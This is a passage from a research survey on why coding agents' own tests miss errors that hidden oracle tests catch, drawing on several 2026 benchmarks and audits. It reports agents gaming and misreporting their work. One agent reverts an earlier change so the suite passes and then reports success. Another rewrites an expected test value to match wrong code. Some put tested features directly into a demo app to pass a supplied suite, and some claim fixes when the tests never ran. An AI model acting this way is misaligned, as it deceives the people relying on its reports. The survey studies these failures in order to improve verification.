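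The tests' coverage was more informative than whether they passed. When an agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification, 54.9% of attempts passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. Among attempts at the same stage, the rates were 50.4% and 38.5%. Even with full coverage, nearly half of the attempts were wrong, and 62% of those followed an earlier unnoticed failure. In another 239 cases, the feature was wrong even though the checks covered every criterion and passed, and no earlier stage had just failed. Faulty logic or a misread specification accounts for 54.4% of these cases, and a missed case or partial implementation for 24.3%. The first author examined 60 of these disagreements to see whether the hidden tests had required something unreasonable. In 46, the expected behaviour was stated in the specifications or followed from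 them, and in the other 14 it followed from the repository as the agent had received it.

In 236 of the 1,304 failed attempts (18.1%), the hidden test suite did not compile against the agent's code, so no test assertion ran. The agent caused 228 of these failures. Interface mismatches made up 61.4% of those 228. In these cases, the agent had left out a function or failed to export it, used the wrong parameter or return type, or declared something twice. An agent's own tests are unlikely to catch a wrong name, because they call the function by whatever name the agent gave it. Yet about three quarters of the missing names were in a specification that the agent had received, 44.1% in the current one and 30.5% in an earlier one. A short script that looked for those names in the code would have found many of these errors without running a test.

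### A benchmark where most submissions are right

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, report a much lower figure, 8%. They took 280 sequences of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects and gave them to ten models, including several that also appear in FeatureArc. Each request starts a new conversation and builds on the code left by the previous one. The hidden tests come from the projects' developers and check both the new behaviour and the behaviour that already worked.

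Agents made 55,487 submissions in their first attempts at all sequences, and they ran tests before 97% of them. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests. The rate for all submissions was 8.6%, which implies roughly 9% for submissions without a passing run before them. A passing test run preceded 59% of the failures.

Submissions that pass the agent's own tests are correct only slightly more often than submissions in general, by 0.3 percentage points here and 2.3 points in FeatureArc. The failure rate after a pass is 8.3% here and 47% in FeatureArc, but this gap doesn't show that the tests here are far better, because more than 91% of all these agents' submissions are correct.

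A smaller sample gives *s* and *f* directly. Cuadron and Gupta took 300 submissions that the hidden tests had accepted and 300 that the hidden tests had rejected, all from earlier runs of five models. The agent's last test run had passed for 73% of the accepted submissions and 78% of the rejected ones. Useful tests should pass more often for accepted submissions, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The agents had also written test files before 21.7% of the rejected submissions and 10.0% of the accepted ones. Harder requests probably lead to both more testing and more mistakes. FeatureArc avoids this problem by comparing submissions within a stage.

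These results are only partly about self-written tests. In 184 of the 300 failures, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success, but in 93 of those the passing run was the repository's own suite. In one case, outdated tests in the existing suite led the agent to undo an earlier change. An earlier request had changed how the Python library lkml writes a named dictionary as text, removing a colon after the key, but two old tests still expected the colon. Claude Fable 5, which had only been asked to add a function for lists, ran the suite and saw the two tests fail. It confirmed that they had failed before it started, then put the colon back so that everything would pass. It reported that all 87 tests passed, but two hidden tests from the earlier requests failed.

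Agents sometimes submit code despite having seen it fail a test. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent's own output named a test that the code later failed in grading, and that test was still failing the last time it appeared in the output. The hidden tests are also sometimes wrong. A model that re-ran the doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, though no person checked its labels.

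Another experiment avoided the stopping problem by fixing the programs in advance. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. For each request, the same author had written a correct and a wrong version. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three, all GPT models, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. For the best reviewer, *s* − *f* was 15 points. Most of the code came from other models, so the experiment measures how well an agent recognises correct code in general more than how well it tests its own.

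### Tests written from a bug report

Models were debugging their code from execution results before agents of this kind were common. Cuadron and Gupta cite *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, a conference paper of 2024, and a finding by Olausson and co-authors from the same year that self-repair depends on the quality of the feedback. If the feedback comes from the model's own tests, something has to guarantee that quality. Sengupta tries to do so with reproduction tests, which have to show the reported bug before anyone uses them to judge a fix. The method has five steps:

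1. One or more models read the text of the issue, and optionally the repository's code, and write short scripts that assert the correct behaviour. They do not see the official tests.
2. The system runs each script on the unpatched code and keeps it only if it fails. Scripts that time out or contain a syntax error are out. A failed import does not disqualify a script, because a broken import may be the bug.
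3. A model compares each failure with the symptom in the issue and drops the scripts that seem to fail for another reason.
4. The agent works on the fix and can run the remaining scripts whenever it likes.
5. When the agent has submitted its final patch, the official tests run once.

If the system has kept a set of tests *A*, the score of a patch in step 4 is

score = (tests in *A* that fail on the old code and pass on the patched code) / (all tests in *A*)

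An optional rule sets the score to zero if the patch breaks a check that used to pass. A patch that makes every test pass counts as "promising". If no test survives steps 2 and 3, the agent has only the project's existing tests, and the system caps the score at 0.9 to record that the fix is unconfirmed.

A spurious test can make a wrong patch look correct, although Sengupta claims that such a test can make a correct patch look wrong but "can never mark a wrong patch correct". Suppose a user of the median function from the start of this report files an issue because `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3, and a model writes `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2`, wrongly using the lower of the two middle values. The test fails on the old code, and it fails on exactly the behaviour the issue describes, so steps 2 and 3 don't filter it out. A patch that returns the lower middle value then makes the only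 test pass and counts as promising, even though it is wrong.

The claim is true in a narrower form. A promising patch must pass every test, so adding a bad test can never promote a patch that already fails another one. This protects the agent only if some other test exposes the wrong patch. Sengupta pools tests from several models so that a test exists if any one of them writes it, but when only one does, there is no other test to expose the wrong patch. The partial scores can fail to separate the patches even when the set includes a good test. If the set contains the bad assertion and `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`, the correct patch and the wrong patch both score one half.

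Good tests can also accept a wrong patch if they check too little. The correct assertion alone would pass a patch that returns the mean of an even-length list, because the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is also 2.5. For `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, that patch returns 4 instead of the median, 2.5. A test that fails on the old code has been shown to reject only that wrong program, and it may accept others. The paper lists among its limitations that the tests can "over-claim (a false-green pass)".

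It is still unknown how often code passes the agent's own tests but fails the oracle. Sengupta says the quantity to report is agreement between the self-written tests and the official grader, but the results do not include it.

GPT-5.5's solved counts from the previous section, 32 of 52 with the tests and 29 in the control, are also inconclusive. All but one of the issues come from two projects (Django and Matplotlib), and the 95% interval around 32 of 52 runs from about 48% to 75%. Another configuration in the same experiments added a mechanism for editing the agent's harness, but the mechanism never accepted an edit, so the run effectively repeated the control. It solved 36 issues, seven more than the control, and that difference is more than twice the apparent benefit of the tests.

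The run logs do suggest that the tests changed how the agent worked. With the full set of mechanisms on, it ran tests about 50% more often than the control, and its episodes were slightly longer. It would take repeated runs on more projects to establish whether the extra testing led to better patches.

### A table component, with and without supplied tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) compared agents that had to choose their own tests with agents that could run the oracle while they worked. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular, using the original code as the specification. A hidden suite of 222 tests operated the finished table in a browser, and the original passed all of them.

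The agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each model had three runs in each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In one condition the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two they could run the suite as often as they liked and saw each test's name and result, but not its code. One of these two conditions came with a warning to treat the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the other had a looser prompt.

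| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No supplied tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Supplied tests, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 |
| Supplied tests, looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 |

Without the suite, the agents wrote between one and 11 files of unit tests and stopped when they believed the work was complete. Between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours were still wrong. If a library must get all 222 right to count as correct, all six runs ended in a false acceptance. Unit tests were a poor choice for a component that people click, sort and resize. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

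The agents with those six scores delivered a library without an application to display it, so Ma and colleagues had to write a small one for each before the browser tests could run. They adapted each application to the agent's design and published them all, but a mistake in one would lower that agent's score.

When the test suite was available, 11 of the 12 runs used it and scored 221 or 222. The other run, by GPT, never ran the suite and scored 161, in the same range as the agents without access. A high score did not always mean that the agent had built the library. The tests ran against a demonstration application that was supposed to use the library's code. Ma and colleagues checked where the working code was for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the 11 runs, at least one of these features worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration.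 One GPT run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

They confirmed the finding by disabling parts of the libraries. When they disabled the resizing code in one GPT library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demonstration had its own copy of that code. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail for a Claude library that the demonstration did use.

The supplied tests also replaced the agents' own. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without the suite and none in any of its six runs with it. A score of 177 from an agent that could not query the tests therefore still estimates how much of the table's behaviour the agent got right without help, while a score of 222 from an agent that could query them mainly shows that it worked until the tests passed. The experiment had three runs per cell and a single task, so it shows that this can happen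 with ordinary products, but not how common it is. Claude put tested behaviour in the demonstration only under the looser prompt, in two of three runs, while GPT did so in every run that used the suite.

### Which rates can be compared

A success rate after a passing test is meaningful when compared with the overall success rate on the same tasks, but comparing it with a success rate from another benchmark is misleading. The values of *s* and *f* transfer better between benchmarks, subject to the cautions in the previous section.

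| Source | Result | Compare it with | Do not compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 52.7% correct after a passing test | 50.4% correct over all attempts | The 91.7% in the BOBA benchmark |
| Wang and colleagues | 52.9% after a passing test, 47.9% after a failing one, on the same stage | Each other | Pooled rates, which mix easy and hard stages |
| Cuadron and Gupta | 91.7% correct after a passing test run | 91.4% correct over all submissions | The 52.7% in FeatureArc |
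| Cuadron and Gupta | Last run passed for 73% of correct and 78% of wrong submissions | With caution, 86% and 82% in FeatureArc | Success rates after a pass, which have a different denominator |
| Sengupta | 32 of 52 issues solved with reproduction tests | 29 and 36 in two runs of the control | Any agreement rate |
| Ma and colleagues | 148–189 of 222 behaviours correct without supplied tests | 161 in the run that ignored the supplied tests | 221–222 in runs that could query the tests |

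## Why do an agent's tests miss what the oracle catches?

In FeatureArc, the agent's last test run passed in 82% of the wrong attempts. An error can get past a test because the agent never tries the input that exposes it, checks the output too loosely or expects the wrong answer. The finite-element study, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gives the most detailed account of these causes. Of the 249 completed runs that failed its benchmark, 146 used SimpleAgent, which only lets a model execute Python and submit an answer, and 103 used OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. Three language models read the record of each run and assigned every label that applied.

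| Weakness in the agent's checks | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They leave out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a cube |
| They rely on general properties as proof | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric matrix as a sign of correct code |
| Code and reference calculation share an unvalidated assumption or error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both |
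| The agent adjusts the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value |
| The agent changes the code after its last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna broke a formula that had passed |
| The assertions are too permissive | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna's tolerance would have let a result of zero pass |

A run can have more than one label, and 137 runs have both of the first two. The counts are approximate because the three models assigned identical labels to only 104 runs, and GPT-6 Astra assigned the final labels for the other 145.

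Like the 28.5%, none of these percentages is a failure rate. The agents made 926 submissions, of which 27% failed, but nobody labelled the 677 that succeeded. Some of the agents that succeeded probably tested only a cube too. Without labels for those submissions, we can't tell from the 73.1% how much leaving a shape untested raises the risk of failure.

### Inputs the agent never tried

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a finite-element program that computes how a three-dimensional solid moves under load, and tested it only on an axis-aligned unit cube. The program passed those tests but failed the benchmark on a distorted mesh, whose elements are not rectangular boxes. The program maps each element from a standard shape to its real one. For a cube like Sol's, this mapping is the same at every point and treats all three directions alike, so a mistake such as swapping the rows and columns of its matrix doesn't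 change the answer.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) asked agents to write test suites for 165 applications, then ran the suites on versions with planted faults. One application, ast-grep, searches code for patterns. Its `run` command accepts several paths, but in one faulty version it ignores the second. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault because its test used two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one and missed it. The suites often tested a command's main function but left out combinations of inputs and edge cases.

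### Checks that wrong code can pass

A test can use the right input and still miss the error. In another faulty version of ast-grep, a user who asks for a completion script for the Elvish shell gets one for Zsh instead. One of Opus's tests made this request, but it checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

Some of the finite-element tests were equally easy to pass. Luna's test allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. GLM-5.2 checked that its stiffness matrix, which relates forces to displacements, was symmetric, but doubling every entry would keep the matrix symmetric and make the displacements wrong. Checks like this can expose some errors without showing that the computed values are correct.

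An experiment is needed to tell whether a test missed an error because of its input or its check. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 291 requirements from Python projects, one at a time, together with a reference implementation. For each requirement, the agent wrote scenarios to run and, separately, checks to apply to any scenario. The researchers then ran these scenarios and checks on an implementation that violated the requirement but passed the project's existing tests. The agents missed 18% to 35% of these violations.

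The researchers kept each agent's checks but replaced its scenarios with ones known to expose the violations it had missed. They could do this only where the agent's tests and the new scenarios called the code in the same way. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about three quarters of the missed violations still went undetected, so the checks were too weak. With the new scenarios, the checks caught about half of the missed violations for GLM-5.3 and about two thirds for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weak checks therefore account for a larger share of the misses in the first two models than in the other two.

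The agents in this experiment had to cover only one requirement at a time. Missing inputs probably matter more when an agent tests a whole application, because the agent has many more combinations to consider.

### Building a program and testing it

*TestSuiteBench* measures both skills on the same applications. These are command-line programs in Rust, Go, C or C++, each with a detailed specification, a reference implementation and a reference test suite. The median specification has about 5,600 words, and the median reference suite has 679 tests. The applications have an average of about 74 planted faults, each designed to break a single requirement. Of these faults, 73% are detected by exactly one reference test.

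In one set of runs, the agents wrote a test suite from the specification without seeing any implementation. In another, they built the application from the same specification.

| Model | Planted faults detected | Generated tests that pass on the reference | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
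| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that "agents can build software they cannot verify". On average, 88% of the generated tests were valid, meaning they passed on the reference implementation, and the agents' own programs passed 82% of the reference tests. But every agent's suites detected less than 60% of the faults.

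The ast-grep example suggests why building might be easier than testing. A programmer can state a general rule once, such as a loop over all the paths, and it will handle two files even if the programmer never thought of that case. A tester has to find the particular inputs on which a broken rule gives a different result, which here means thinking of the two-file case and writing a test for it.

Uncertainty about the right answers does not explain the low detection rates. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults it detected rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol's suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites, so more tests might have helped. Size isn't the whole explanation, because Opus's suites were only 9% smaller than the reference suites and still missed more than 40% of the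 faults. Sol detected 46.5% of the faults at the highest reasoning effort and 31.3% at the lowest, but the highest cost about five times as much.

The word "build" in that conclusion is too strong, because a program that passes 92% of 679 tests still fails more than 50. The 82% and the detection rates have different denominators, so the gap between them does not measure how much harder testing is. The planted faults are also unusually narrow, and an ordinary bug that breaks many tests at once would be easier to catch. The agents' suites ran on planted faults, not on the agents' own programs, so the results do not give a false acceptance rate for an agent checking its own work.

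In other ways, the benchmark made testing easier than usual. Egashira and colleagues derived the specifications from the reference tests and refined them until few of the failures in trial runs came from unclear wording. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, Sol detected 25.5% of the faults when it worked from the benchmark's specification and 4.0% when it worked from that documentation.

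A model's coding score is a poor guide to how well it writes tests. In the finite-element study, 15 models also wrote code and tests separately, without running anything. Claude Fable 5.1 led at writing code, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty versions assigned to them. GPT-5.6 Luna got 54.1% of its programs right but came third at testing, with 74.3%.

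### One misreading in both the code and the test

Kimi K3 had to write a function that updates the stress in a metal bar as it deforms permanently. It used the wrong meaning of one material parameter, both in the function and when calculating the expected results for its tests. Its tests passed, but the function failed four of the five benchmark checks. Testing more inputs would not have exposed the error if the agent had calculated their expected results in the same way.

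The 71 runs with this label show that shared errors occur, but not how they arise. The agent may have misread the task before writing anything, or it may have copied its expected answers from the finished code. Zhong and colleagues tested the second possibility by repeating the experiment on 100 of their requirements with the faulty implementation as the reference. The agents did not know in either version whether the reference was correct, and they were told to follow the specification, not the code.

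| Agent | Violation detected, correct → faulty reference shown | Correct implementation rejected | Right verdict on every implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

Both versions had the same requirement, so the 19 to 31 points lost in the last column come from the code the agent was shown. Claude Opus 5 in particular often wrote checks that accepted the faulty implementation and rejected the correct one. Agents also copied from correct code. In the main experiment, 15% to 27% of their sets of checks demanded things that the specification did not, and so rejected an implementation that met the requirement.

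An agent that tests its own work usually has the code in view, so it faces the same influence. The experiment used code from someone else, so it does not show how strong that influence is when the agent wrote the code itself.

### Tests that only confirm the chosen solution

In a *VerifierBench* case from the web framework Django (issue 11734), GPT-6 Astra had to write a verifier that would accept any valid fix for the issue and reject invalid ones. Astra included a rule that protected too many source files from changes, so the verifier rejected valid fixes in files named `__init__.py`. Astra tested the verifier carefully, working through several technical problems until the verifier accepted a valid fix to a different file, `query.py`, and rejected an invalid one. It still missed the mistake because none of its examples of a valid fix edited an `__init__.py` file.

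Only a valid fix in an `__init__.py` file could have exposed the problem with Astra's rule, and Astra would have had to question the rule to think of writing one. Any further fix in `query.py` satisfies the rule, whether or not the rule is justified. If a bad fix edits an `__init__.py` file, the verifier rejects it, which looks like the right result even though the reason is wrong. *VerifierBench* calls this kind of testing confirmatory self-testing.

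The Django case ended in a false rejection, but the same habit can also lead to false acceptance, as with the solver that Sol tested only on a cube. Running more tests on a cube cannot reveal a mistake that has no effect on a cube. A test is evidence against a particular mistake only if that mistake would make the test fail.

False rejections were more common than false acceptances in *VerifierBench* overall. Across 19 models, the verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. In the records that allow a breakdown by task, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task. A single unjustified condition can make a verifier do this.

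The explanation is based on a close reading of 16 verifiers, all chosen because they had failed. Eight fit the Django pattern, but a sample chosen this way can't show how common the pattern is. The paper suggests tracing each condition in a verifier back to the task, then testing it with a solution that differs in a way the task allows. It did not test whether agents do better with this advice.

### Tests the agent changes to fit the code

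When a test fails, either the code or the test may be wrong, and the failure does not show which. On another metal-bar task, Kimi K3's test contained the correct expected stress, but its code gave a different value. Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the code. The revised tests passed, but the unchanged code failed three of the five benchmark checks.

In *SpecGuardBench*, when their checks rejected the faulty reference, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always decided that the checks were wrong. Their final checks then often accepted the faulty code, which explains most of the fall in their detection rates in the table above. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always blamed the implementation. They detected almost as many violations as before, but they also kept checks that the specification did not support, and these rejected the correct implementation.

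When a test fails, an agent that habitually blames the test will accept its own mistakes, and one that habitually blames the code will sometimes rewrite a correct program to satisfy a bad test. If the agent revises its tests over many rounds, a wrong choice in one round can become the standard for the next. It is better to check the specification, or a worked example with a known answer, before changing the code or the test.

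### A partial pass taken for completion

In 15 finite-element runs, the agent changed its code after the last test, so the version that passed was not the one it submitted. On the metal-bar task where Kimi K3 changed its test, GPT-5.6 Luna passed its own tests and then edited the formula for plastic strain, the permanent part of the deformation. The submitted version produced a negative accumulated strain, which is physically impossible. Fourteen of the 15 runs were in SimpleAgent, which required the latest execution to finish without an error but did not check that the agent had executed the code it was submitting. Comparing the submitted code with the last tested version would prevent this mistake without better tests.

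Agents also claim success when the tests have not run at all. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a Django repair in which the model Devstral Small 2 used a name it had not imported. The edit was in a function that the test runner calls at startup, so the runner crashed before it reached either of the two requested tests. Devstral still reported a fix. When Gao restored the original function for startup only and switched back to Devstral's version before the tests began, both tests ran and failed.

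Sometimes the tests run but do not exercise the project's code. An agent that cannot easily run a project may write a script that imitates the relevant part. Gao screened 2,283 submissions for such scripts and confirmed five. All five passed on the unfixed code as well as on the agent's version and the official fix. Tests of the real behaviour passed only on the official fix. Two of the agents submitted their work after seeing their script succeed. Sengupta's rule that a reproduction test must fail on the unfixed code would have rejected all five scripts.

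In one of the five cases, the script did import Django, but it supplied the data that a database query should have fetched, so the faulty ordering code never ran. Importing the right library, or even calling it, therefore doesn't show that a test reached the code in question.

A patch can also genuinely pass a test that checks less than the request. In Django issue 13516, calling `flush()` on an output wrapper did not pass the call on to the underlying stream. Qwen3-Coder made every write flush the stream but did not fix the explicit `flush()` call. The project's test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then asserts that the underlying stream was flushed at some point. The flushes triggered by the writes were enough to satisfy that assertion. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the explicit call, Qwen's patch failed. The patch also introduced an error on output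 objects that support writing but not flushing.

The agent did not write that test. The patch also passed the additional official tests that Gao selected, so an oracle made of those tests would have accepted it. Gao examines individual issues in depth, so these examples do not show how common any of the problems are.

An agent can also finish without having seen a successful test. The other eight verifiers that *VerifierBench* examined never accepted a complete valid example before the agent delivered them, and each agent acknowledged this in its final message. These verifiers then rejected all 72 valid solutions in the evaluation. One cause was a limit of 20 executions in the task environment, which exploration and testing had to share. With high reasoning effort in the Pi harness, Astra used up the limit on 77 of 127 tasks, compared with 4 at low effort. Extra exploration can leave too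 few executions for testing.

### Would a second model or a fresh session catch the error?

A fresh session starts without the first session's interpretation of the task, and a different model may make different mistakes. But both are given the same specification as the first session, and an ambiguous sentence in it can mislead them in the same way.

The correlated failures in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment are the classic reason for caution. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.01%. Correlated failures raise that rate, up to 1% if the programs fail on exactly the same inputs. The same arithmetic applies to a program and a test by different authors. In *SPECA*, Kamba and Sannai make a similar point about Ethereum clients, which are separate implementations of one specification. Comparing the clients finds errors when they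 disagree but reveals little when they all misinterpret the specification in the same way.

In *TestSuiteBench*, different models' tests often missed the same planted faults. Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed about 46%, 62% and 62% of the faults. If their misses were independent, about 18% of the faults would have gone undetected by all three, but 41% did. Adding the other two models' test suites to Opus's raised the detection rate only from 54% to 59%. This overlap could occur even if the models didn't misread anything, because some faults are harder for any tester to find.

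Repeated runs of one model also share mistakes. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of 480 tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten runs gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the runs disagreed, the most common value was wrong 53% of the time, so agreement was some evidence that a value was right. These are office tasks, so the 34% is not an estimate for code.

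The same paper also has evidence in favour of fresh sessions. Its verifier is the model that did the work, running in new contexts with access to the source files and a list of common mistakes. One context investigates the points on which the ten runs differ, and another looks for errors in what they agree on. The verifier then picks the best run and corrects it. This raised Opus's average score on five benchmarks from 49.6 to 56.1. The same model with the same tools, but without the list and the division of work, reached 53.1. Combining the two investigations in one context lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so separating them accounts for a small part of the gain.

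The method helped least with shared errors. On banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing among ten runs gained 0.6 points when all ten gave the same answer and 6.1 points when they disagreed. The verifier worked in a fresh session, but in about 70% of the cases where it missed a shared error, it had checked a correct intermediate result and stopped there, as the first sessions had, without reaching the mistake in a later step.

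For code, the best evidence that a fresh context helps is the trial by Sion and April, in which the same model detected more planted faults when it started from one. The finite-element study separated the roles further by using two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, one to write the code and the other to write tests from the specification. The tester could run the program but could not read its source, and only the tester could approve a submission.

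In one run, Fable checked its program on a solid that deforms uniformly and matched the known solution almost exactly, but uniform deformation did not expose the program's errors. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved the interior with it, but the interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative, and the third version passed Astra's 27 tests and the benchmark.

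Over all tasks, the gain from adding a second model as tester depended on which model wrote the code. Astra got 70 of 85 submissions correct when it wrote the code alone in a single response, and 79 with Fable as the tester. Fable got 74 correct alone and 75 with Astra as the tester. The pairs also had an advantage unrelated to the second model, because a model working alone in a single response could not run its code. The study did not include a run in which either model tested its own code with the same budget.

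In the remaining 16 of the 170 paired submissions, the code was wrong even though it had passed all its tests and the tester had approved it. All six failures with Astra as the coder came from two of the 17 tasks, as expected if both models find the same tasks difficult.

There is stronger evidence for hiding the code from the tester than for changing the model. *SpecGuardBench* shows that seeing faulty code distorts the tests an agent writes, and a tester that works only from the specification avoids that influence. If the specification is ambiguous, the tester also needs an expected answer from another source, such as a published solution, an earlier version of the program or the person who asked for the work.

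## What changes when the agent optimises a speed or a score?

An agent that fixes a bug claims that its code now works, but an agent that speeds up a program or improves a plan's score claims both that the new output is valid and that it is better than the old one by a stated amount. Either claim can be false when the other is true, so an oracle for optimisation has to check both.

Benchmarks usually combine the two in one score. *KernelBench* (2025), which asks models for faster code for graphics processors, counts a program only if it is correct and beats a given speedup. In *Accelerate Bench*, a program with wrong output scores zero, and a correct one scores the share of the original runtime that it saves:

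score = 1 − (new runtime / original runtime)

A correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5, and one that is no faster earns nothing.

The two claims also affect each other, because skipping part of the work is an easy way to save time. In a bug fix, a missing test lets a mistake through only if the agent happens to make that mistake. But an optimising agent looks for whatever scores best, and the highest-scoring programs may well do something its check should have forbidden.

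### A delivery route that is too short

In an invented example, a van delivers from a depot to four shops, each 20 km from the depot and 1 km from each of the others. Every shop has ordered 5 crates, and the van holds 10. The current plan makes three trips, one to a pair of shops and two to single shops, for a total of 41 + 40 + 40 = 121 km.

An agent writes a check that every route starts and ends at the depot and that the van visits each shop once. It then finds a single trip of 20 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 20 = 43 km and reports a saving of 64%. An oracle that also checks the capacity limit rejects this plan, because the van would have to leave with 20 crates. The best valid plan makes two trips, each to two shops, which takes 82 km and saves 32%.

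The agent added up the distance correctly, so measuring it again would not expose the problem. An invalid route has no oracle score, so no score gap can be calculated. The single trip is shorter than every plan that respects the limit, so a better search algorithm would only find it sooner.

### An audit of accepted GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch include kernels for common operations, and people now use language models to write faster ones. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the kernels that an optimisation harness had accepted.

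Shah and Shrestha (2026) carried out that audit in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. They started from 8,920 published training examples for a system called Dr. Kernel, each ending in a kernel meant to replace a piece of PyTorch code. They selected 3,134 kernels for seven kinds of operation and kept those with a recorded speedup. The data has no correctness field, so they treated a recorded speedup as a sign that the harness had accepted the kernel. They then dropped kernels that their checks could not handle or that failed because of the software environment, which left 2,638.

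The usual test runs such a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed shape and accepts the output if it is close to PyTorch's. The test needs some tolerance because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. But a common setting allows an error of up to 0.01 plus 1% of the right answer, so a kernel can return 0 where the right answer is 0.005 and still pass.

Shah and Shrestha wrote twelve stricter checks, ten of which apply to these kernels. They cover other shapes, very large and very small values, lower-precision number formats and repeated runs on the same input. One check puts infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0) into the input. Several checks need no tolerance, such as the one for whether NaNs appear in the same positions as in PyTorch's output.

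At least one check failed for 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% (1,043 kernels) had a failure that no choice of tolerance could excuse. Of these 1,043, 868 returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returns a NaN or an infinity. Without that check, the 39.5% drops to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha count this mismatch as a fault because each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, and hiding a NaN can turn a visible training error into silently corrupted data. Someone whose inputs never produce a NaN or an infinity might not care, so the 39.5% is hard to interpret without the 8.7%.

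Other faults are harder to excuse. One matrix-multiplication kernel returned the same block of memory on every call, so a new result could overwrite an earlier one. This shortcut produced its recorded speedup of 4.04.

Shah and Shrestha also ran their copy of KernelBench's standard check on all 2,638 kernels. The full table follows from the counts they give:

| | Audit passes | Audit fails | Total |
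|---|---|---|---|
| Standard check passes | 985 | 1,487 | 2,472 |
| Standard check fails | 14 | 152 | 166 |
| Total | 999 | 1,639 | 2,638 |

The two agree on 43% of the kernels, and kappa is about 0.06. This is partly because all of these kernels had already passed a harness, so few were likely to fail a similar test. In the same way, an agent that stops at its first pass submits nothing that fails its own tests. The imbalance between 1,487 and 14 is still large. Tightening the tolerance removes only a small part of the disagreement. When Shah and Shrestha used a stricter version of the standard check, with a tolerance of 0.0001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers, 1,263 kernels still passed it and failed the audit.

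Some of the audit's verdicts are open to dispute. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 of the disputed kernels by hand, drawn from every type of failure, and judged 16 to be clearly broken. Another 8 were wrong only under a strict tolerance, and 7 fell outside what the checks should cover. The 39.5% figure also covers only one collection. In a second collection, of 213 kernels from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, they judged 20.2% faulty after excluding numerical precision failures. Most of the faulty kernels broke when the input shape changed.

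In both collections, the acceptance test belonged to the system that produced the kernels. The audit therefore shows how much a standard numerical test can miss, but it does not give a false acceptance rate for tests that an agent writes itself.

### Faster than what, and on which input?

Suppose an agent speeds up a program that processes a table. The original takes 0.9 seconds to start and then 1 second per million rows. The agent cuts the start-up time to 0.4 seconds and changes nothing else.

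| | Agent's input: 100,000 rows | Oracle's input: 20 million rows |
|---|---|---|
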